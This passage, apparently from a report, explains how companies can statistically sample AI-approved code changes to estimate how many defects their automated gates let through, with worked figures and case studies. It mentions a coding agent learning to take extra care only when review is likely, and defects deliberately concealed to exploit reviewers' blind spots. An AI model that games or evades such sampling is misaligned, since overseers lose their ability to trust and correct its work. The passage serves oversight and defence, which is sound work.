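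The agent's description of its change can mislead too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In its hypothetical example, an agent links a small interface change to an unrelated issue, and the pull request's author approves the link without looking. Other agents then summarise the change using the wrong issue and pick a reviewer with the wrong expertise. A sampling reviewer needs to know what the change was for, but can learn that from the original request and read the agent's summary after reaching a verdict.

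Little evidence shows that such blinding improves code review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about AI-authored PRs and calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue, because its data cover only what reviewers say they would do.

Hiding the author's seniority seems more important than hiding whether the author used AI, because Butler and colleagues found lower ratings for code labeled as a junior author's.

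### Keeping the draw unpredictable

Authors who can predict which changes people will read can take more care over those and less over the rest. If the company reads every 33rd PR, an engineer in a hurry can wait until someone else has opened the one that will be read. An agent might adapt to the schedule without planning to. If its training rewards changes that pass review, and the company only reviews changes opened on Mondays, the agent could learn to take more care on Mondays than on other days.

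The safest time to draw the sample is after the gates have approved the change, when the author can no longer alter it. A computer generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. The company should keep the seed secret until the draw and then log it, so that an auditor can rerun the draw and confirm that nobody removed an awkward change from the sample.

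If the company holds drawn changes for review before they merge, an author whose change is drawn could close the PR and submit the same code again, with a 97% chance of escaping review. The original draw should therefore carry over to any resubmission.

### Dividing the reviews between tiers

A simple random sample of 300 from the example month would contain 30 medium-risk changes on average, but by chance it could easily contain 22 or 38. Stratified sampling removes this source of luck. The company splits the changes into groups called strata, here the two tiers, and draws a fixed number at random from each. It then weights each tier's defect rate by the tier's share of all changes:

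escape rate = 0.9 × low-tier rate + 0.1 × medium-tier rate

The obvious choice is proportional allocation, in which each tier gets the same share of the reviews as it has of the changes. That means 270 low-risk and 30 medium-risk reviews. The standard error measures how far the estimate typically lands from the truth by chance. For each tier, take the square of its share of changes, multiply by p(1 − p), where p is its defect rate, and divide by its number of reviews. The standard error is the square root of the sum:

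√(0.9² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 270 + 0.1² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 30) = 0.0055

This is 0.55 percentage points, barely better than the 0.56 of a simple random sample. (The formula leaves out a small correction for reading 3% of all the changes.)

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of reviews among tiers to minimize the standard error. Neyman allocation gives each tier reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no verdict is √(p(1 − p)). A tier in which nearly every change is sound varies little, so each review there adds less information. The product is 9,000 × 0.0705 = 635 for the low tier and 1,000 × 0.218 = 218 for the medium tier. Dividing 300 reviews in that ratio gives about 223 to the low tier and 77 to the medium tier.

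| Allocation | Low-risk reviews | Medium-risk reviews | Defects found on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 270 | 30 | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| Neyman | 223 | 77 | 5.0 | 0.49 |
| Equal | 150 | 150 | 8.3 | 0.55 |

Neyman allocation has a modest advantage over proportional allocation, which would need about 381 reviews to match the Neyman figure. That is about 80 more reviews, or 13 hours of work at ten minutes each. An equal split finds the most defects, but it estimates the escape rate no better than proportional allocation does because it samples too little from the tier that holds 90% of the changes.

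Reading time can also differ between tiers. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) adjusts for this by dividing each tier's score by the square root of the time one review takes. If medium-risk changes took four times as long to read as low-risk ones, the ratio of medium-tier to low-tier reviews would halve.

Neyman's formula requires the defect rates, which the company is trying to find out. It could estimate them from a small pilot, but a pilot of 50 low-risk changes would have a 78% chance of containing no defects. The estimated rate would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further reviews to the low tier, which holds 45 of the 95 defects. Morikawa and colleagues tested for this kind of failure on a collection of online comments. Methods that ignored the uncertainty in a small pilot's estimates could do more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation. Their own method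 chooses each new item using a randomly drawn guess at how much each group varies, and draws from a wider range for groups it has sampled less. It stayed within about 8% of the ideal.

Proportional allocation often does almost as well as more complex designs. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of 200 exam answers written by GPT-5.5, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers from each group, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true rates. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons on people's ratings of AI answers. Unequal allocation sometimes helped, but it made the estimate worse where the automatic scores indicated high confidence and the human ratings still varied. An adaptive method that chose items partly based on pilot results beat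 proportional sampling for only 4 of 19 systems.

A company that is starting out should therefore probably use proportional allocation. Once it has several months of findings, it can move some reviews to the medium tier while keeping a fixed minimum in the low tier.

### Weighting what reviewers find

With Neyman allocation, medium-risk changes make up 26% of the sample but 10% of all changes. If the company simply divided the 5 defects it finds on average by 300 reviews, it would get a defect rate of 1.7%, nearly twice the true rate.

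The statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published the general solution in 1952, which is to divide each finding by its probability of selection:

estimated number of defective changes = sum of 1 / (probability of selection), over the defective changes found

A low-risk change has a 223 in 9,000 chance of selection, so a defect found in the low tier stands for about 40 defective changes. A medium-risk change has a 77 in 1,000 chance, so a defect there stands for about 13. If reviewers find one defect in the low tier and four in the medium tier, the estimate is 40 + 4 × 13 = 92 defective changes, or 0.92% of the 10,000 changes.

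This weighting works because every defective change counts as one on average over repeated draws. For example, about one draw in 40 selects a given defective low-risk change, which then counts as 40, and in the other draws it counts as zero. The average of the estimates is therefore the true total. The estimates will miss defects in any change that has no chance of selection, because it counts as zero in every draw whatever its weight.

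Large weights make the estimate vary a lot from month to month. With four medium-tier defects, the estimate is 0.52% if reviewers find no defects in the low tier, 0.92% if they find one and 1.33% if they find two. They would find none in about a third of months. One false alarm in the low tier adds 40 nonexistent defects to the estimated total, so a second person's check matters most for findings in that tier.

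### Drawing by risk score

The company can also make each change's chance of selection rise with its risk score. Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Each item's weight is its number of views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and an item without a score gets a typical one.

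The computer picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, divides −log(U) by the item's weight, and takes the items with the smallest values. A language model labels these items, and people check a random subset of its labels. The risk score never counts as a verdict, and the estimate weights each result by the inverse of its selection probability.

In a year of daily use, this method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations per sample as weighting by views alone. But giving the score too much weight can widen the confidence interval. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before computing the weights. Using the unmodified score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score, and squaring it narrowed the interval by a further 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unmodified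 score.

The same thing would happen with code. If a change with a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection were sampled and found defective, it would count as 5,000 defective changes, and the estimate for the example month would jump by 50 percentage points. A floor of 1% on every change's chance of selection would limit the jump to one percentage point.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated score much worse at telling violations from harmless items, the estimates stayed right on average, but the interval widened by 63%. This suits code review, because the sample is partly meant to reveal where the risk score is wrong. However, a risk score may help less in code review than it did at Pinterest. Meta trained its score to predict incidents, so it may do little to find faults that don't cause any, such as discounts that expire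 a few hours early.

### Anthropic's practice

Anthropic says people review a risk-weighted sample of its automated approvals. Clinton explained in August 2026 that the company sorts its codebases into tiers by risk and decides how much to automate in each. Some entire codebases still require human approval. The company logs the signals and reasoning behind every automated approval. Separate tests check rules that must always hold, such as that no user can read another's data, and trigger further manual reviews.

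New AI reviewers start in shadow mode, where they aren't allowed to approve anything. They post comments for people to approve until the team trusts them, and the team tries to get malicious changes past them. Clinton warns that the whole structure degrades if nobody samples an agent's decisions.

*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) describes how the team moved away from having people review every change. Over more than six months, the team stopped reading changes to certain files where the AI reviewer had caught every issue. Code owners, the people responsible for particular areas, still review every critical change to the core of the product. A team can compare the AI reviewer with people only while people are reading the same changes. Once they stop, the team needs people to read a sample to find out whether the AI reviewer still catches everything.

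Clinton also reports that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The other two-thirds would presumably have been missed, although these were hard cases that had already passed whatever review existed at the time.

Clinton doesn't give the sampling fraction, report what the reviewers found, or explain what "risk-weighted" means. The term could mean a random draw with known, unequal probabilities, as at Pinterest, or that people read the approvals that look riskiest. Only the random draw would let Anthropic estimate how many defective changes its gates approve.

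## What a sample can and cannot detect

Suppose a company randomly samples 300 of the month's 10,000 auto-approved changes, and reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. How useful this result is depends on what the company wants to know. A sample of 300 gives a rough estimate of how common defective changes are. It can show that the gates let defective changes through only if it happens to contain one, and it can reveal an increase since last month only if the increase is large.

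### The chance of finding at least one defect

Assume for now that reviewers recognise every defect. If a share p of the changes is defective, a change drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. All n changes in a sample are sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one defective change is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Escape rate | 100 reviews | 300 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 3,000 reviews |
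|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The formula treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when reviewers read a small share of the changes. At an escape rate of 0.1%, the month's 10,000 changes include 10 defective ones, and a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them. Reviewers can prove that the gates let defects through by confirming a single one, but they would have to read every change to prove that the gates let none through.

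### The rule of three

The same formula gives an upper bound on the escape rate when reviewers find nothing. The bound is the rate at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely, so set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If reviewers find no defects in 300 reviews, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is 0.99%. At any higher rate, they would have had more than a 95% chance of finding a defect. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for n reviews is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons reporting operations without complications and recommended it for samples above 30. At 30, the rule gives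 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

| Upper bound wanted | Reviews needed if none is defective | Reviews needed if one is defective | Reading time if none is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 5,000 hours |

The reading times assume ten minutes per change. A company that expects to find the occasional defect should plan for the larger number from the start. The bottom row is impractical for most companies because 29,956 reviews would take more than eight years at 300 a month.

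A clean sample is weak evidence that something has improved. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's rate at 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known rate. A group of 167 patients on the old agent would have had a 78% chance of no serious reactions.

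The bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate, and using it as one can understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate were at its rule-of-three bound, the chance that the baby had the disorder would be 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead used their best estimate of the rate and put the chance at 5.3%.

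A company can make the same mistake when it corrects its escape rate for reviewer error. If reviewers raise no false alarms on 300 sound changes, the upper bound on their false alarm rate is 1%. If the company uses that 1% instead of zero to be careful, it can halve its estimate of the escape rate.

### What Vercel's numbers can establish

Vercel saw no reverts among 671 changes that skipped review. The exact formula above gives an upper bound of 0.45% on the revert rate. Vercel's figure of 0.6% comes from the Wilson method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion. With no events, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96, which gives 0.57%. The Wilson bound is higher mainly because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the exact bound puts the whole 5% at one end. Both bounds are well below Vercel's safety threshold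 of 1%, but they apply to the revert rate, not the escape rate.

The comparison with the reviewed group, where engineers reverted 2 of 513 changes, is much weaker. The Wilson interval for the revert rate is 0.1% to 1.4% in that group and 0 to 0.57% in the unreviewed group. The true rates could be equal, or either could be several times the other.

Comparing the rule-of-three bound for one group with the observed rate in the other would be a mistake. The unreviewed changes had no reverts, but they would look worse because their bound (0.45%) is higher than the observed rate for the reviewed changes (0.39%). *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule of three to compare treatments can mix methods in this way.

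How large a comparison has to be depends on its power, the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of changes needed in each group is then approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 comes from the two error chances, as (1.96 + 0.84)². This formula gives the figure of about 6,000 changes per group for detecting a doubling of Vercel's revert rate. With groups the size of Vercel's and a rate of 0.39% among reviewed changes, the rate had to increase roughly fivefold, to about 2%, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

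### Noticing that the escape rate has risen

The power formula also applies when a company compares one period's sample with the next. Starting from an escape rate of 1%, the approximate sizes are:

| Escape rate rises from 1% to | Reviews needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 |
| 3% | 765 |
| 5% | 280 |

A company that reads 300 changes a month can therefore expect to notice a jump to 5% within a month. To notice a doubling from 1% to 2%, it would have to compare almost eight months of reviews with the next eight. If it merges 10,000 changes a month, the doubling adds 100 defective changes each month, so nearly 800 extra would have merged by then. Testing for a rise every month also produces more false alarms.

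### When reviewers miss defects

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every defect they read. If they miss some, the chance that a review turns up a defect is p multiplied by the detection rate, and the bound becomes 3 / (n × detection rate). If reviewers recognise half the defects, a company needs 598 clean reviews for a bound of 1%, up from 299. If they catch only 38%, as they might if rare defects are as easy to miss in code as in images, it needs 787.

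An average detection rate can hide the fact that reviewers never recognise a certain kind of fault, perhaps because nobody on the team has the specialist knowledge. Reviewing a larger sample will not reveal such faults. Nor can the detection rate be assumed constant when faults are deliberately concealed, because whoever hides them can target what reviewers tend to overlook.

### When defects come in batches

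An agent that adds the same setting to 30 services may make the same mistake 30 times. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, measured how often models repeat security flaws. They had six models write web applications, scanned the code for flaws, and checked how often a flaw that a model had introduced with one feature, such as user registration, came back when the same model built that feature in another program. Their recurrence score ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flaws also recurred across unrelated kinds of application, such as online shops and internal dashboards, which suggests that they reflect tendencies of the model. The scanners only recognise known patterns, and newer models may repeat different flaws, but they probably still repeat some.

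Repetition matters most when reviewers read whole batches, which they may do to save time, since the thirtieth similar change takes far less time to review than the first. In an extreme case, 9,000 changes come in 300 batches of 30, and every change in three of those batches is defective, so the escape rate is 1%. Reading 300 changes drawn one at a time gives reviewers a 95% chance of finding a defect, while reading ten whole batches, which is also 300 changes, gives them only about a 10% chance.

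Real batches are rarely all sound or all defective. With batches of 30 and a correlation of 0.1 between changes in the same batch, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. Reading ten whole batches (300 changes) then gives about as much information as reading 77 changes drawn individually (300 / 3.9). If reviewers find no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate is about 4%, though the company may have believed it was 1%.

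Drawing changes one at a time avoids this loss when the company only wants to know about the month it sampled. Predicting next month's rate is harder, because it may depend on whether one widely used runbook goes wrong. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results on tests of safety-critical software, in which even small departures from independence significantly affected what the tests could justify. One advantage of batches is that when a reviewer finds a repeated mistake, engineers can search for the other copies and fix them together.

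### One very bad change

A random sample of 300 from a month's 10,000 changes has a 3% chance of including any particular change, such as a one-line permission edit that lets a reporting tool read every customer's records. If reviewers detect half of the bad changes they read, they have a 1.5% chance of catching that edit. If the gates let through one such change every month for a year, reviewers would have about a 17% chance of catching at least one of the twelve. To have a 95% chance of drawing one particular change, they would have to read 95% of all changes.

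The company could sample changes with higher risk scores more often, but a change that the gates wrongly classed as safe probably has a low score too.

Rare disasters also distort estimates of cost. Suppose the gates let through 95 ordinary defects that cost $500 each, along with one data leak that costs $2 million. Reviewers who recognise every defect in their sample would find about three of the ordinary ones and probably miss the leak. They would then estimate the month's damage at about $50,000, when it is more than $2 million. Their estimate of the escape rate would still be fine, because a data leak and a broken discount code each count as one defect.

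### Faults that no single change contains

The two PRs that together let anyone claim a refund from the online shop could also come from different tasks, months apart. The refund function, which leaves the identity check to other code, might merge in March, and the page that calls it without checking identity might merge in May.

If both changes had been on the same month's list, a 3% sample would have contained both 0.09% of the time (0.03²). They were on different months' lists, so no monthly sample could contain both. A reviewer who drew the May change might notice the missing check, but only after reading the refund function. Otherwise, reviewers could find every change sound and report an escape rate of zero while the shop remained open to fraud. To find such faults, someone has to test or examine the combined system, for example by trying to claim another customer's refund.

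### Old samples after a model update

A company that reads 300 changes a month needs ten months to collect enough clean reviews for a bound of 0.1%. If it replaces the model that writes the code, or the one in its gates, every three months, it never has more than 900 reviews of the current combination. Those reviews alone can give a bound no lower than 0.33%.

The older reviews still have some value, since a new model usually performs better than the one it replaces. But a model that is better on average may still make mistakes that its predecessor never made, and the older samples contain no examples of them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes methods for applying evidence from an old situation to a new one when there are grounds to think that the system is "no worse" in the new one. Such grounds are hard for a company to find before it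 has read a new sample.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the same difficulty for software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time. They also say that someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). Applied to model updates, this formula gives a 10% chance that the ninth update causes trouble after eight that caused none.

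### The 1993 argument about very low failure rates

Some failures are so damaging that a company would want their rate below one in a million changes. To show this from clean reviews alone, people would have to read 3 million changes, which would take 500,000 hours at ten minutes each. The company in the running example would need 25 years to produce that many changes. Even if people had read all 331,720 changes that Meta's RADAR merged and found no such failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 110,000.

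Aircraft engineers met this problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. Software that just meets the requirement fails after 10 billion hours on average, so engineers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

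The two NASA researchers then examined ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

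Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions ran on a million inputs, and far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that feasible testing can't justify assuming independence. If shared failures occur once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably show none, yet that rate could be a thousand times higher than independence implies.

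The same objection applies to a company that relies on several gates. Suppose tests miss 10% of defects and an AI reviewer misses 30%. The company can multiply these rates to estimate that 3% of defects get past both, but only if the defects that tests miss are no harder for the AI reviewer to catch than the rest. If they are harder, the true figure is higher, possibly as high as 10%.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Someone who begins with no idea how reliable a program is, and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it runs for another t hours at:

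t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure to expect an even chance of it lasting another billion. Fixing bugs during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In the data from one command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than 4.

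A reviewer reading code may spot a fault that would almost never show up when the code runs. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. One careful review can therefore reveal more about a change than thousands of test runs. But it reveals little about the changes that nobody read. Showing that faults are rare among those takes many clean reviews, just as showing that failures are rare takes many clean test runs.

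### What can supply the missing evidence

Software can be very reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that some products, such as telephone switches, had shown high reliability in long use. Their argument is about what anyone can know beforehand. In a follow-up, *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they objected to readers treating this argument as a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and faster computers had already made much longer tests practical. Once tests are long enough, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that marks the results as right or wrong can be trusted. Similarly, a company could have an AI reviewer read 3 million changes, but the result would depend on what that reviewer fails to notice. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014)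 argues that people can quantify software reliability in some meaningful cases, though probably not in all.

Prior evidence can lower the bound. If a tool has deleted unused code for years and the compiler rejects any deletion that breaks something, the analysis of a clean sample of 300 deletions should take that into account. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues start from the old agent's record and a 95% belief that the new one is at most five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. One objection is that most of the reassurance comes from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants to expect a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must already nearly believe in the million before testing starts.

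Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who claims to know less needs more clean runs. One who considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% sure that the next 46 will succeed. One who specifies only how likely the probability is to fall within each of three ranges, and assumes the worst within each, needs between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. A company that relies on prior evidence should therefore write down its assumptions and check how much the bound changes under more cautious ones.

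Containment limits how much harm a failure can do, so the company no longer needs to prove that failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British guidelines for nuclear power didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more safety had to get it from separate protective systems. A software company can similarly give the reporting tool a database account that can read only one customer's records. The one-line permission change then exposes nobody else's data, whether or not a reviewer reads it. Staged releases and feature flags also contain harm, but only from faults that someone notices in time. The tool and the account's permissions also have to be kept separate, because if the same agent can edit both, one misunderstanding could undo both protections.

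A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every possible input. If a gate requires a proof that no request can return another customer's records, the proof covers every change that passes, including the 97% that nobody samples. The gate could also catch faults that arise from several changes together if it checks the whole system after each merge. Proof was far from practical for most software in 1993, but researchers have since proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification.

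Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations about proof. The first was that the proof itself may contain a mistake, although they expected better techniques to make this much less likely. The second was that a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may leave out something important. An engineer at the online shop could specify that a discount stops working after its expiry date, and an agent could prove that its code does this. If the specification measures the date by the server's clock, customers in time zones behind the server's will still lose their discounts hours early.

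## Using sample findings to tighten or relax automated checks

Calibrating a gate means setting it so that the measured escape rate stays below a chosen limit. If reviewers find too many blocking defects in the sample, the company tightens the gate so that people review more changes. If they find few enough, the company can relax the gate and let more changes merge unread.

The company first has to choose the limit, and factories have worked on the same problem since the 1940s. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, surveys methods for inspecting goods as they come off a production line, including a formula for the defect rate at which inspection pays for itself. Applied to code review, it is:

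break-even rate = cost of a review / (cost of a merged defect − cost of fixing it before the merge)

Suppose a review costs $10 of an engineer's time, a merged defect costs $600, and fixing it before the merge costs $100. The break-even defect rate is then 2%. Above that, reading every change costs less than the defects it prevents. If reviewers recognise only half the defects, the break-even rate doubles to 4%. A single data leak can account for most of the average cost of a defect, so changes to permissions need their own, much lower limit.

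Hryniewicz also reports that if the defect rate never changed, the cheapest policy would be to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the rate was above or below break-even. Sampling is worth paying for only when the rate can cross that threshold. Escape rates can, because companies keep replacing the models that write and check their code. A company also doesn't know which side of the threshold it is on until it has read a sample.

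### Each defect is both a case and a count

A confirmed defect shows engineers a specific mistake that the gates missed, and they can respond with a new test, rule or instruction to the agent. The defect also counts toward the estimate of the escape rate.

Suppose a reviewer at the online shop finds the time-zone fault in a sampled change. Engineers add a test with a customer in another time zone, tell the agent to use the customer's local date, and search the codebase for the same mistake. One finding is enough to justify these steps, but it is too little to estimate the escape rate precisely, because one defect in 300 reviews is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

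After engineers add rules to a gate, they need a fresh sample to test it. Suppose reviewers find 3 defects in 300 changes, and engineers write three rules to stop them. If the engineers rerun the gate on the same 300 changes, it approves nothing defective, but only because they wrote the rules to catch those defects. In the example month, the gates let through 95 defects among 10,000 changes. If all 95 were different mistakes, the three rules would stop only three of them, and the escape rate would fall from 0.95% to 0.92%. If a third of the 95 were mistakes about dates, one good rule could stop about 30.

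A repair can also cause new faults. An agent that now uses the customer's local date everywhere may apply it to a tax deadline that the law sets in one time zone. Reviewers could not find this fault in the old sample, because the agent wrote all of those changes before it had the instruction.

Even a fresh sample will rarely show that one repair has lowered the escape rate. Stopping 32 of the 95 defects would lower the rate from 0.95% to 0.63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, reviewers would have to read about 12,000 changes before the repair and 12,000 after it. Engineers can test the rule with less work by writing a few dozen new changes with different date mistakes and counting how many the rule stops. They still need the fresh sample to check the gate as a whole.

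### Tightening takes less evidence than relaxing

Suppose a company's limit on the escape rate is 1%. If it reviews 35 changes and finds two defective ones, it has good reason to tighten its automated checks, because at an escape rate of 1%, a sample of 35 would contain two or more defective changes less than 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the company needs to review 299 changes and find no defective ones, or 473 and find only one.

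Needlessly tightening the gate is also easier to correct than wrongly relaxing it. If the company tightens it needlessly and sends the month's 1,000 medium-risk changes to human reviewers, it spends about 167 hours on reviews and can reverse the decision next month. If it relaxes the gate wrongly, defective changes merge, and some may stay unnoticed for a long time. It therefore makes sense to tighten on a suspicion and relax only on strong evidence. A single finding of a serious enough defect, such as a leak of customers' records, justifies sending all similar changes to human reviewers until engineers understand what happened.

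The company can also predict the effect of tightening from the sample it already has, because the current gate approves every change that a stricter version would approve. Suppose reviewers find 5 defects in 300 changes, and 4 of them are among the 60 changes with the highest risk scores. If the gate had sent those 60 to people, the remaining 240 would have contained one defect, a rate of 0.4% instead of 1.7%. The 0.4% is probably too low, because the company chose the new threshold after seeing where the defects were, so it has to check the rate on new changes.

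Relaxing the gate is harder because the sample contains none of the changes that a looser gate would add.

### Changes the gate has never approved

Relaxing RADAR's threshold at Meta let through changes that could not have appeared in any sample of earlier approvals. Adams and colleagues judged the relaxation by the reverts and incidents that followed.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as evaluating a new way of making decisions with data collected under the old way. Bail is a standard example. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if the judge grants it, so its records can't show how a more lenient judge's decisions would turn out.

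For code, the missing verdicts are easier to get because people still review the changes that the gate rejects. The company can run the looser gate in shadow mode on those changes and compare its decisions with what reviewers found. Suppose the looser gate would have approved 500 of them, and reviewers found blocking defects in 15, an escape rate of 3%. If the looser gate added 2,000 such changes a month to the existing 10,000, the overall rate would rise only from 0.95% to 1.3%, so a company that watched only that rate could miss how much worse the new changes were.

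The company should draw a random sample of the changes that relaxing the gate would add, and have reviewers apply the written standard to the version that the gate would have approved, which is usually the first one submitted. A low revert rate among these changes doesn't show that they would do well without human review, because their authors may have fixed them in response to comments before they merged.

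Another difficulty arises if engineers choose which changes get human review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when decision-makers act on unrecorded information, the data can provide only a partial answer, such as a range for the error rate. A definite answer requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for which cases have a known outcome, apart from chance, and that every kind of case has some chance of having a known outcome. A fixed threshold on a recorded risk score satisfies the first assumption, but an engineer who requests a review on a hunch violates it. Random sampling satisfies the second because it gives changes below the threshold a chance of review, without which their outcomes would remain unknown.

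*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests that when the outcomes of some kinds of case are never known, a model can treat experts' decisions as the correct answer if the experts always decide that kind of case the same way. A company whose reviewers had approved 500 library updates in a row would count such updates as sound, but this works only if the reviewers actually read them.

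### Rewind's week in shadow mode

Rewind compared its AI reviewer, Diff Vader, with people before letting it approve anything. North reports that engineers first ran a simulated version on about 3,000 past PRs to see how many it would approve and where it would disagree with the people who had shipped them. The finished system then reviewed every PR in more than 400 repositories in shadow mode for a week. Rewind required 90% agreement before the system could go live. Over the shadow week and the first live week, people agreed with about 99% of the system's approvals on PRs they also reviewed, and Rewind linked no reverts or incidents to the approved PRs.

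Agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all changes are sound. Suppose two gates each judge 1,000 changes, 20 of which are defective, and a person who makes no mistakes judges them too. Gate A approves everything, and gate B stops 15 of the defective changes along with 15 sound ones:

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes approved | 980 | 965 |
| Defective changes approved | 20 | 5 |
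| Agreement with the person, all changes | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement with the person, approved changes only | 98% | 99.5% |
| Escape rate | 2% | 0.5% |

Gate A does nothing, yet its decisions match the person's as often as gate B's do. Rewind's measure is better than overall agreement because it covers only approved PRs. People objected to the remaining 1% or so of approvals, which is a raw escape rate. If reviewers catch half of all blocking defects and raise no false alarms, the true rate would be about 2%. If the objections were about minor matters, the rate among defects that reviewers can recognise could be close to zero. The 90% requirement was loose because a gate could have met it with one defective change in every ten approvals.

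The sample was also small. Rewind merges around 40 PRs a day and its reviewer approves about 40% of them, so two weeks would give roughly 200 approvals. If people had reviewed all of them and objected to two, the 95% upper bound on the objection rate would be about 3%. Many of these PRs were one-line version updates for an internal library, which people would nearly always approve. North expects the share of PRs that Diff Vader approves to fall as the system covers more new application code, and agreement could fall for the same reason. Diff Vader also posted its verdicts on the PRs during the shadow week, so reviewers may have seen an approval before forming their own opinion.

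A more useful measure is the percentage of changes the gate would have approved among those in which people found a blocking defect. This is 100% for gate A and 25% for gate B. Few real changes contain blocking defects, so a week in shadow mode may produce only a handful, but the company can add changes with planted defects.

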